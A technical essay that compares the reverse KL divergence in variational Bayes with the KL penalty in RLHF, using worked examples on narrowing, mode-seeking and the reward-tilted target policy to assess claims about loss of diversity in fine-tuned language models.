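# Reverse KL in Variational Bayes and RLHF, and What Fine-Tuned Policies Keep

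## Variational Bayes, KL divergence and the penalty in RLHF

Variational Bayes is a statistical method for approximating probability distributions that are too difficult to compute exactly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgements of the models' output. The two methods come from different fields, but both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Variational Bayes uses it to choose the best approximation, while RLHF uses it as a penalty to keep the model from moving too far from its starting point.

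The KL divergence between two distributions generally depends on their order, so anyone who uses it has to choose a direction. Variational Bayes and RLHF both usually use reverse KL. Reverse KL tends to make variational approximations too narrow, and language models tend to give less varied answers after RLHF and similar training. Many papers attribute the less varied answers to the same narrowing effect. It is less clear that this explanation is right, because the two methods put different distributions into the formula.

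### The two directions of KL divergence

Take two distributions, a and b, over the same set of outcomes. For each outcome, divide its probability under a by its probability under b and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability under a:

KL(a||b) = Σ a_i log(a_i / b_i)

The result is never negative, and it is zero only when a and b are equal. The direction matters because KL(a||b) averages over outcomes drawn from a, so an outcome that a rarely produces has little weight, even if b produces it often.

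Suppose a is a biased coin with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for heads and tails, and b is a fair coin, (0.5, 0.5). With natural logarithms:

KL(a||b) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

KL(b||a) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511

Most of the gap comes from tails. The two coins' probabilities of tails differ by a factor of five, and that difference has a weight of 0.1 in the first calculation and 0.5 in the second.

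Which of these numbers is the reverse KL depends on which coin we are adjusting. Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives the usual definition that if q is the distribution in training and p stays fixed, forward KL is KL(p||q) and reverse KL is KL(q||p). From here on, "reverse" means that the trained distribution comes first. The reverse KL is 0.368 if we adjust the biased coin towards the fair one, and 0.511 if we adjust the fair coin towards the biased one.

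Papers name the two directions of KL differently, so it helps to check each paper's definitions. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) calls forward KL "inclusive" and reverse KL "exclusive". *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) adds the names M-projection (forward) and I-projection (reverse), and describes forward KL as "zero avoiding" because it penalizes an approximation that gives zero probability to a possible outcome. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies "zero-forcing", normally a label for reverse KL, to forward KL. Notation also varies. In *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, p is the trained distribution and q is the target, so its reverse KL is written KL(p||q), which most statisticians would read as forward KL.

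### Variational Bayes

Bayesian statistics treats unknown quantities as having probabilities. A statistician starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. If z stands for the unknowns and x for the data, Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x)

The numerator is usually easy to calculate. The denominator p(x), called the evidence, is harder because it is a sum or integral over every possible value of the unknowns. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting data points into clusters. With K clusters and n points, the sum has K^n terms, one for each possible assignment of points to clusters. For three clusters and a hundred points, that is about 5 × 10^47 terms, too many to compute.

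The traditional method for this problem is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior by a long random walk. It becomes exact if the walk runs for long enough, but it can be slow. Variational Bayes uses optimisation instead. The statistician chooses a variational family, a set of simpler distributions, and searches it for the member q with the smallest KL(q||p), where p is the posterior. A common choice is the family in which all the unknowns are independent. The true posterior is often not in the family, in which case q is the closest approximation the family contains.

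KL(q||p) contains the evidence term, which we can't compute, but this term is the same for every q and can be dropped. The remaining terms give the evidence lower bound, which we can calculate, and the q that maximises this bound also minimises the KL divergence. Reverse KL is also practical because it is an average under q, which is chosen to be simple. Forward KL would require an average under the posterior, which we couldn't compute in the first place.

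The drawback is a loss of accuracy. Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally underestimates how spread out the posterior is, which they attribute to the objective itself. When the posterior has several separate peaks, or modes, the approximation may also settle on one and leave out the rest, which is called mode-seeking. Forward KL is known instead as mass-covering, because it spreads probability over every region where the target has some. According to Amos, the two directions can favour different solutions when the family is not expressive enough to match the target, a condition that others often omit when they repeat the contrast.

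### RLHF and its checked-answer variant

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy, usually written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Researchers apply the term to language models by treating the response as the action.

Before reinforcement learning, developers train the model on a large body of text and then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate given responses. Lambert shows in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT minimises a forward KL, with the distribution of training responses as the first argument and the model as the second. A frozen copy of the model, most often taken after SFT, becomes the reference policy, π_ref.

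Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set out the rest of the recipe. Working at OpenAI with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, they proceeded as follows:

1. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and human labellers picked the best one.
2. The researchers fitted a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r, so that its scores predicted the labellers' choices.
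3. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning to write responses with high scores, less a penalty for departing from the reference policy.
4. For some tasks they collected new comparisons on the changed policy's responses and fitted the reward model again.

In step 3 the policy maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π||π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, and β the strength of the penalty. In practice the computer samples a response from the policy and subtracts β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from its score. A response that the policy now gives twice as often as the reference would loses 0.69β, and one it gives half as often gains the same amount. Because the samples come from π, these adjustments average out to the KL divergence with π in first place, i.e. the reverse one. The forward version, which *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) writes out next to it, has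 KL(π_ref||π) in the penalty instead.

The responses in step 3 are on-policy, meaning the current version of the model produced them. SFT trains on a fixed set of responses from elsewhere, which may be very unlike what the model would write. This difference in data is easy to confuse with the difference in KL direction, because SFT and RLHF differ in both.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same training loop but replaces the learned reward model with a program that marks each answer right or wrong. It suits mathematics and coding, where such checks exist. Some RLVR runs drop the penalty. RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, shows an example with β set to zero, in which the divergence from the reference rises and then fluctuates while the reward increases. The penalty is still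 standard in RLHF, and Lambert describes it as the most popular form of regularisation in implementations as of 2026.

### What the penalty was for

The penalty is older than RLHF for large language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) borrowed it from control theory and applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. A network trained on real melodies produced music that wandered, so they trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory. To keep this training from overwriting what the network had learned from data, they penalised KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original network.

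They also had variety in mind. In the simplest scheme they considered, a note earns a reward for being likely under the original network, and the best policy is then deterministic: it always plays the single best next note. The KL penalty differs from that scheme by one term, which we can see by splitting it up:

KL(π||π_ref) = −H(π) − E_π[log π_ref]

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. Lowering the divergence therefore means raising the entropy as well as choosing notes to which the original network assigned high probability. Jaques and colleagues considered this ideal for text, music and molecules, where variety in the samples is critical.

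Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to language models trained on human preferences, and gave three reasons for it. It acts as an entropy bonus. It keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, because that model was trained on the reference policy's responses and may score very different text wrongly. It also keeps the text coherent and on topic in the tasks where they asked labellers to judge only style.

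So both of the papers that established the penalty expected it to protect variety. The more recent complaint is that it destroys it.

### The inference from one method to the other

The complaint is that RLHF and RLVR make a model lose modes because they use reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put this strongly in *The Choice of Divergence*, where they write that the mode-seeking nature of the reverse KL between the policy and the reference policy "theoretically forces the policy to converge on a single high-probability solution". They propose penalising forward KL or another mass-covering divergence instead. But they also observe that models trained with no KL term lose variety too, so the penalty can't be the only cause.

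Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL, but they mean the divergence from the policy to a distribution built from the rewards, not to the reference policy. They argue that without an entropy bonus, this distribution shrinks to the single highest-scoring response. This is a weaker case against reverse KL than it looks, because the best match to a single response is that response in either direction of the divergence. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) makes the same kind of argument for models that generate images.

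Some papers disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) credits the penalty with maintaining the original model's fluency and diversity, and argues that maximising reward without a penalty leads to collapse. It treats RLHF as a form of variational inference in which the posterior is the target policy π*, which exactly maximises reward minus penalty, but points out that the divergence from π* is different from the penalty term. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between mode-seeking and mass-covering "commonly believed" and shows that it need not apply to a penalty.

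In variational Bayes, q starts out different from the posterior and has to approximate it from within a family of distributions that may not include it. In RLHF, the policy typically starts as an exact copy of the reference policy, so the KL penalty is initially zero in either direction. Without a reward, training would not change the policy.

### Four things a policy may keep

"Losing modes" refers to several different losses, and the evidence differs for each. Suppose a prompt asks for a proof of a theorem, and the reference policy gives a correct algebraic proof 80% of the time and a correct geometric proof 20% of the time.

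A trained policy that can still produce both proofs has kept several good answers. Researchers usually measure this in RLVR with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@10. One that has a 20% chance of solving each problem scores 20% at pass@1 but about 89% at pass@10. Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because a policy that gave the algebraic proof every time would still score 100% on this problem.

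A policy could also keep producing both proofs but shift from 80/20 to 99/1, which would preserve its good answers but not their relative frequencies. This loss matters most where there is no single right answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people disagree about which response is better, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective vastly over-represents the majority's preference. When two answers have equal rewards, however, the optimal policy keeps the ratio they had under the reference policy, according to the project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). By that account, our two proofs would stay at 80/20 if they were rewarded equally.

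Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained to prove theorems might get worse at writing database queries. The analogy with variational Bayes has led to opposite predictions about forgetting. Li and colleagues argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that mode-seeking makes it worse. Lambert argues that mode-seeking protects old skills, because the policy can move the part of its distribution that concerns the new task and leave the rest unchanged.

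Finally, the fine-tuned policy may keep behaviour that developers don't want. The reference policy may have learned to produce offensive or dishonest text from its training data, and because the KL penalty compares only probabilities, it pulls the policy towards the reference's bad behaviour as well as its good behaviour. Whether the bad behaviour survives depends on how strongly the reward discourages it. Jaques and colleagues found that, with the penalty in place, their reward for following musical rules could significantly reduce the original network's failures while the melodies remained varied.

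## Why reverse KL makes variational Bayes too narrow

Papers that attribute the loss of variety after RLHF to reverse KL use an explanation from variational Bayes. The explanation holds there for many common approximations, but the narrowing comes from the direction of the divergence combined with a variational family too simple to match the posterior. A few small examples show both causes.

### The evidence lower bound

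Variational Bayes avoids computing the evidence p(x) by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. To derive this bound, start from the definition of the reverse KL:

KL(q||p(z|x)) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(z|x)]

Bayes' rule lets us replace the posterior p(z|x) with p(x, z)/p(x), where p(x, z) is the prior times the likelihood, p(z) p(x|z). The evidence does not depend on z, so it comes out of the average:

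KL(q||p(z|x)) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(x, z)] + log p(x)

Rearranging gives

log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q||p(z|x)), where ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(x, z)] − E_q[log q(z)]

The left-hand side is the same for every q, so raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound. Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai (2022), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, also derive the bound from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. That derivation is shorter, but it doesn't show that the gap between log p(x) and the ELBO is exactly the KL divergence.

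Suppose the unknown z has only two values, and for our data p(x, z) is 0.03 for the first value and 0.01 for the second. The evidence is 0.04, its logarithm is −3.219, and the posterior is (0.75, 0.25). If we guess q = (0.5, 0.5), the ELBO is

0.5 log(0.03/0.5) + 0.5 log(0.01/0.5) = −3.363

The shortfall of 0.144 is the KL divergence from our guess to the posterior. With q = (0.75, 0.25) the shortfall disappears. In a real problem we couldn't add up the evidence like this, but we could still calculate the ELBO for two guesses and see which is better.

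We can also group the terms as E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q||p(z)), a reward for explaining the data minus a reverse KL to the prior. This has the same form as the RLHF objective. Variational Bayes therefore has two reverse KLs, one to the prior and one to the posterior. The well-known narrowing concerns the fit to the posterior.

### Why statisticians use this direction

Because the averages in the ELBO are all taken over q, a computer can estimate the ELBO by drawing samples from q and averaging log p(x, z) − log q(z) over them. It can estimate the gradient in a similar way. *Markovian Score Climbing* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Blei, 2020) explains that these gradient estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, and that ordinary stochastic optimisation can use them to find a local optimum.

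Forward KL lacks this advantage. We can drop the term E_p[log p] because it doesn't depend on q, but estimating the remaining term, −E_p[log q(z)], requires samples from the posterior. Naesseth and colleagues say that researchers often choose reverse KL for computational convenience, so its popularity isn't evidence that it gives a better approximation.

### Zero-forcing, term by term

Some of the terms q log(q/p) that make up a reverse KL are negative, which makes them awkward to read as costs. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, uses a version with a correction added:

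q log(q/p) − q + p

The corrections sum to zero over all outcomes because q and p each sum to one. With them, each term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

If the target gives an outcome probability 0.001 and the approximation gives it 0.1, that outcome contributes 0.1 log(100) − 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.362 to the reverse KL. If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the approximation nearly leaves out an outcome that the target often produces, the contribution is only 0.094. For forward KL, the contributions are 0.094 in the first case and 0.362 in the second.

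The difference becomes extreme near zero. If p shrinks towards zero while q stays fixed, the reverse KL penalty grows without limit, so the approximation must be zero wherever the target is, a property called zero-forcing. If q shrinks towards zero while p stays fixed, the penalty rises only to p, so the penalty for leaving out a region equals the probability it contains. Minka concludes that the best approximation keeps the regions with the largest total probability, which aren't necessarily the ones with the highest peaks.

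Suppose q leaves out a fraction m of the target p's probability and keeps the rest in the right proportions. Then the reverse KL is KL(q||p) = −log(1 − m), which is 0.105 if q omits a tenth of the target and 0.693 if it omits half. Forward KL is infinite in both cases.

Minka illustrates zero-forcing with two binary variables. The variable x is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, and y always equals x. We approximate the pair with a q in which x and y are independent. If q allows both values of either variable, it sometimes produces x ≠ y, which is impossible under the target, so the reverse KL is infinite. Only two approximations have a finite divergence. Setting both variables to 1 gives log(4/3) = 0.288, and setting both to 0 gives log 4 = 1.386. The best fit therefore raises the probability that x = 1 from 75% to 100%, even though adding y gave no new information about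 x.

In this example, forward KL gives both x and y their correct marginal probabilities, 1/4 and 3/4. But x and y are still independent in the fit, so it gives 3/8 of its probability to pairs that can't occur.

Reverse KL can be split into E_q[log q] − E_q[log p]. The second term narrows q, because it becomes very large when q puts probability where p has almost none. The first term is minus the entropy of q, so making it smaller spreads q out. One common explanation of the narrowing gets this sign wrong. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Jerfel, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same split but attributes the light tails of the fit to the first term penalising the entropy of q.

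### Two correlated variables

The standard illustration has two unknowns, z₁ and z₂, whose posterior is a Gaussian with mean zero, variances of 1 and correlation ρ = 0.9. Its contours are long, thin ellipses along the diagonal, because z₁ and z₂ tend to be high together or low together. We approximate the posterior with a factorised Gaussian q, in which z₁ and z₂ are independent and have variances v₁ and v₂. The contours of q are circles or ellipses with horizontal and vertical axes.

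With the means at zero, the reverse KL is

KL(q||p) = ½[(v₁ + v₂)/(1 − ρ²) − log(v₁v₂) + log(1 − ρ²) − 2]

Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives 1/(1 − ρ²) = 1/v₁, so v₁ = 1 − ρ² = 0.19, and v₂ is the same. For forward KL,

KL(p||q) = ½[1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + log(v₁v₂) − log(1 − ρ²) − 2]

which is smallest at v₁ = v₂ = 1, the true variances. The table compares these two fits with one in between.

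| Variance of each variable in q | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.83 | 3.43 |
| 0.44 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 3.43 | 0.83 |

A variance of 0.19 is a serious error because the approximation's 95% interval for z₁, ±0.85, contains only about 61% of the true posterior probability.

The error comes from the thin direction of the ellipse, along which the difference z₁ − z₂ has variance 0.2 under the posterior. If q had the correct variance of 1 for each variable, the difference would have variance 2 under q, and much of q would lie where the posterior is almost zero. Reverse KL penalizes that heavily, so the best q shrinks. Because q can't represent the correlation, it can't shrink in the thin direction alone, and it also loses width along the long axis. The sum z₁ + z₂ has variance 3.8 under the posterior and 0.38 under the fit.

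The fit is too narrow for the individual variables and along the long axis, but too wide in the thin direction, where it gives the difference a variance of 0.38 instead of 0.2.

### More variables, and other measures of width

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) shows that, for a Gaussian posterior with any number of variables, the best factorised Gaussian under reverse KL has the right means. The variance it gives each variable is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The paper credits an earlier statement of this result to *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011). In our example, each diagonal entry is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, so each variance is again 0.19.

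This number is the variance a variable would have left if we already knew all the others. For example, if we knew z₂ exactly, z₁ would have variance 0.19. The factorised fit uses this conditional variance in place of the overall one. Knowing the other variables can't make a Gaussian variable more uncertain, so the fitted variance is never too large. Margossian and Saul prove this for every Gaussian, and also prove that at least one variance is too small unless the variables are independent.

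Margossian and Saul also look at the entropy of the whole distribution. Shrinking the variances lowers the entropy of q, but ignoring the correlations raises it, because correlated variables are jointly less spread out than independent ones with the same variances. In our example, shrinking takes away 1.66 nats (the unit of entropy and KL when we use natural logarithms) and ignoring the correlation adds back 0.83. The fit's entropy is therefore 0.83 nats lower than the posterior's, which is exactly its KL divergence from the posterior. They prove that this equality always holds for the best factorised fit to a Gaussian.

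The two measures can come apart badly. If every pair of variables has correlation 0.9, the formulas give:

| Number of variables | Fitted variance (true value 1) | Missing entropy per variable, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The approximation's entropy per variable becomes almost exactly right while each variance is wrong by a factor of ten, so someone who measured only the entropy would miss the error.

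*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves an impossibility theorem: a factorised approximation cannot, in general, match the true distribution's variances, precisions (the diagonal of the precision matrix) and generalised variance (the determinant of the covariance matrix) all at once. In our example, each variable in q needs a variance of 1 to match the true variances, 0.19 to match the precisions, and √0.19, or 0.44, to match the generalised variance. Reverse KL matches the precisions and forward KL matches the variances, so changing direction moves the error from one measure to another.

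All of this is exact for Gaussians but holds more loosely for other posteriors. When Margossian and Saul fitted factorised Gaussians to several non-Gaussian models from the Bayesian literature, the fits underestimated the variances on average, but not every one.

### Two peaks

Showing mode-seeking requires a different example, in which the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with variance 1, centred at −4 and +4, and the family contains only single Gaussians.

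If q is centred on one of the peaks with variance 1, it matches half of the target almost perfectly and leaves out the other half. As we saw, leaving out half gives a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. A broad Gaussian centred at zero covers both peaks but also the empty stretch between them. The best of these has a standard deviation of 3.47 and a reverse KL of 1.87 nats. So the best fit under reverse KL covers one peak and gives the other almost no probability.

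The same calculation with the peaks closer together gives a different answer:

| Peaks at | One-peak fit (reverse KL) | Best centred fit (reverse KL) | Standard deviation of best centred fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 2.05 |
| ±3 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 2.74 |
| ±4 | 0.69 | 1.87 | 3.47 |

When the peaks are at ±2, the dip in density between them is shallow, so placing probability there adds little to the reverse KL, and the best fit spreads over both peaks. The best fit switches to covering only one peak when they are about 5.6 standard deviations apart.

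Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, found a similar threshold by experiment. They fitted a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two by gradient descent on reverse KL, starting it exactly on one peak. When the peaks were less than about 5 standard deviations apart, the Gaussian moved to the midpoint anyway, but when they were farther apart it stayed where it was. When they repeated the experiment with narrower and wider peaks, the threshold scaled with the width.

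Their threshold is a little lower than 5.6 because gradient descent only finds the nearest local minimum. Between 5 and 5.6, a fit that starts on one peak can get stuck there even though the centred fit is better. The reverse can happen with the peaks at ±4. The centred fit is then a local minimum, so a small change to its mean or variance increases the divergence, and an optimiser that started with a broad Gaussian in the middle could stay there without reaching either peak.

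Gelberg and colleagues studied Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights rather than fixed values. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so each peak of the posterior has many identical copies elsewhere. An approximation that covered only one copy would lose nothing of value. But in a network small enough that the true posterior could be calculated, the approximation fell between two copies, where the weights give a worse function. The damage was small in their larger test, on recognising handwritten digits, where a method that accounts for the copies raised the widest network's accuracy from 95.43% to 95.55%.

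These results also conflict with Minka's claim that if the target is a hundred identical Gaussians in a row, forming a plateau, the best zero-forcing approximation is only as wide as one of them. This is true for some of the more extreme divergences Minka considers, but not for reverse KL. If the Gaussians are one standard deviation apart, the reverse KL is about 3.2 nats for a fit as wide as one of them and about 0.5 for a fit fifteen times as wide. Reverse KL penalises putting probability in empty regions, and there are none between the Gaussians in a plateau.

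The Gaussian that minimizes forward KL always has the same mean and variance as the target, so it covers both peaks however far apart they are. For peaks at ±4, it has mean 0 and variance 17, and its forward KL is 0.72, compared with 15.3 for the one-peak fit. But its density is highest at zero, midway between the peaks, and it puts about 19% of its probability between −1 and 1, where the target has about 0.1%. If we wanted samples that looked like the target, the one-peak fit would be much better.

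### The family has to exclude the target

Both examples depend on a family that can't represent the target. The factorised Gaussian has no correlation, and the single Gaussian has no second peak. If q can be any Gaussian in the first example, or any mixture of two Gaussians in the second, then it can equal the target exactly. Both directions of KL are then zero at the same q, which is neither too narrow nor missing a peak.

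We can watch this happen with the two peaks at ±4. Fix one component on each peak and let only the weights vary, so that q gives weight w to the right-hand peak and 1 − w to the left. The peaks barely overlap, so the reverse KL is very nearly

w log(w/0.5) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/0.5)

At w = 1 this is 0.69, the same as for the one-peak fit above. It drops to 0.64 at w = 0.99 and keeps falling to zero at w = 0.5. So minimising reverse KL moves probability back to the missing peak when the family allows it. The single Gaussian stayed on one peak because it couldn't reach the other without covering the gap.

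Jerfel and colleagues claim that reverse KL underestimates the target's covariance under the same condition that Amos states. This condition matters especially for a language model, which is a far more flexible family than a single Gaussian.

Even with a flexible family, the optimiser may not find the best q. If q could be any distribution and we adjusted its probabilities directly, the optimiser wouldn't get stuck in a false minimum, because reverse KL is a convex function of those probabilities. Adjusting the parameters of a mixture or a neural network is harder and can get stuck. Estimating from samples adds another difficulty. If q has almost no probability at the second peak, samples from q will almost never land there. From a Gaussian centred at +4, about one sample in 32,000 falls below zero, and nearly all of those are still far from −4.

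### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to choose a richer family for q. Ganguly and colleagues describe structured variational inference, which puts some of the dependencies between variables back into q, and warn that this can make the optimisation harder. When the posterior has several peaks, variational boosting builds a mixture one component at a time. Jerfel and colleagues say that with reverse KL, components sometimes collapse to a single point, and the usual fixes don't always prevent it.

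Expectation propagation keeps the simple family but uses forward KL instead of reverse KL. It treats the posterior as a product of factors, for example one for the prior and one for each data point, and gives each factor a simple approximation. For one factor at a time, the algorithm replaces the approximation with the real factor and finds the distribution in the simple family closest to the result in forward KL. If the family is Gaussian, this means matching the mean and variance. The algorithm then updates that factor's approximation and moves to the next. Each step is manageable because it uses only one real factor, but minimising forward KL one factor at a time is different from minimising it for the whole posterior. Jerfel and colleagues note that the procedure might not converge and might not give a representative posterior.

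Other methods try to minimize the whole forward KL. One approach draws samples from q and weights each by p/q, so that samples from regions where q puts too little probability count for more. Naesseth and colleagues explain that the plain version of this estimate is unbiased but can have a very high variance, and that rescaling the weights to sum to one makes it more stable but biased. Jerfel and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the forward KL, so the approach works worst when q fits p poorly, which is when we need it most. For the one-peak fit above, with its forward KL of 15.3, that suggests millions of samples, even though the problem has only one variable.

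Jerfel and colleagues reduce the problem with boosting, which builds a mixture one component at a time. They fit the first component with reverse KL and later ones with forward KL, using samples from the current mixture. They prove that the result approaches the best available mixture, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of components.

Naesseth and colleagues use a Markov chain instead. At each step, their algorithm moves the chain once, to a new value of z, and then adjusts q to make that value more probable. The chain never restarts, so over time its values come to resemble draws from the posterior. Under certain conditions, the algorithm converges to a local optimum of forward KL. However, it brings back some of the sampling that variational Bayes was supposed to avoid. Naesseth and colleagues also acknowledge that if the family is too simple, a forward KL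 fit can still stretch over regions where the posterior is small and predict poorly.

There is a neater solution when we can simulate data from the model. We draw many values of the unknowns from the prior and simulate a dataset for each. Each value is then a sample from the posterior for its own dataset, so we can train a neural network by forward KL to turn any dataset into an approximate posterior, without sampling from a posterior separately. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) reviews methods of this kind. Training can take a lot of computation, but the network then handles each new dataset quickly, so the method is useful mainly when the same problem comes up many times.

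The α-divergences connect the two KLs through a parameter α. In Minka's notation, they approach reverse KL as α goes to 0 and forward KL as α goes to 1. At α = 0.5, the best fit to our correlated pair has a variance of 0.44, which is the middle row of the first table. Minimising an α-divergence is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence with the exact distribution raised to a power. Minka's *Power EP* uses α-divergences inside expectation propagation because a well-chosen power can cancel exponents that would otherwise make the calculation intractable.

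An intermediate α can give the same answer as reverse KL. In Minka's example of x and its copy y, every α up to 0.5 does so, making x certain to be 1. Above 0.5, the fit gives both values of x some probability, but it matches their true probabilities only when α reaches 1. At that point, it puts 3/8 of its probability on pairs that can't occur.

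## What the KL penalty asks of a policy

In variational Bayes, q narrows when it approximates a posterior outside its family. In RLHF, the target policy π*, which combines the reference policy with the reward, corresponds to the posterior, so we have to work out the form of π* before we can look for the same narrowing.

### The target policy

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π||π_ref)

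Both terms are averages over responses from π, so we can write them as one average:

J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π_ref(y)]

Now take −β outside and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β E_π[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This would be a KL divergence if π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) summed to one over all responses. It usually doesn't, so we divide by its sum, Z:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

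Replacing the product with Z π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

Z is the same for every policy, so maximising reward minus penalty means minimising the reverse KL from π to π*. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this also holds within a restricted set of policies, where the best policy is the one with the smallest KL(π||π*). In *Lecture 10* of his textbook's accompanying course, Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" because it multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

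Suppose the reference policy proves our theorem algebraically 40% of the time and geometrically 10% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 50%. A correct proof earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The factor for a correct proof is e², or about 7.39, so π* gives an algebraic proof 70.5% of the time, a geometric proof 17.6% of the time, and a wrong proof 11.9% of the time. The table compares four policies.

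| Policy | Expected reward | KL(π\|\|π_ref) | Reward minus penalty | KL(π\|\|π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.434 |
| Always the algebraic proof | 1.00 | 0.916 | 0.542 | 0.350 |
| Correct proofs only, 80/20 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.653 | 0.127 |
| Target policy π* | 0.88 | 0.328 | 0.717 | 0 |

In every row, reward minus penalty equals 0.717 minus half of the last column.

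### The same objective in Bayesian terms

Dividing J by β and rearranging gives

log Z = J(π)/β + KL(π||π*)

This is the identity from variational Bayes in which the log evidence equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence to the posterior. The other parts match too:

| Variational Bayes | Penalised reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Prior p(z) | Reference policy π_ref |
| Likelihood p(x\|z) | exp(r/β) |
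| Evidence p(x) | Z |
| Posterior p(z\|x) | Target policy π* |
| Approximation q | Policy π |
| ELBO | J/β |

To treat a reward as a likelihood without any observed data, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no "optimality variable", which is "yes" with probability exp(r(y)) when the response is y. This requires rewards of zero or less, but we can subtract the maximum reward from all of them without changing π*. For example, if β is 1 and r(y) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then Z is the probability that a text from the reference policy is inoffensive, and π* is the reference distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

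The penalty strength β sets how much the evidence counts. Because exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 has the same effect as making the same observation ten times independently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes training without a penalty as an infinite update.

### Two divergences

The objective therefore involves the same two reverse KLs as variational Bayes. The penalty, KL(π||π_ref), corresponds to the divergence from the prior. The mode-seeking explanation is about KL(π||π*), which corresponds to the divergence from the posterior. In variational Bayes, the divergence from the prior works against narrowing, because without it the best q would put all its probability on the value that explains the data best.

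The penalty and the divergence from π* also behave differently during training. In our example, the penalty starts at 0 and the divergence at 0.434. If training succeeds completely, the penalty rises to 0.328 and the divergence falls to 0.

Some papers conflate the two. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) suggests that the shift from supervised training to reinforcement learning with reverse KL may explain mode collapse, and proposes other divergences for the penalty. But replacing the penalty changes both π* and how the policy approaches it, so an improvement wouldn't show that mode-seeking had caused the problem. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues blame the divergence from a reward-based target. Their complaint is closer to the one from variational Bayes, but it still depends on something preventing the policy from matching the target.

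### Does the target policy keep variety?

Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty protects variety. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response, or some mixture of responses tied for the highest score, even if the reward describes people's preferences perfectly and training explores every response. They cite work on translation, summarisation, story generation and code in which maximising reward made the output less fluent or less varied. They accept that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one, but point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is.

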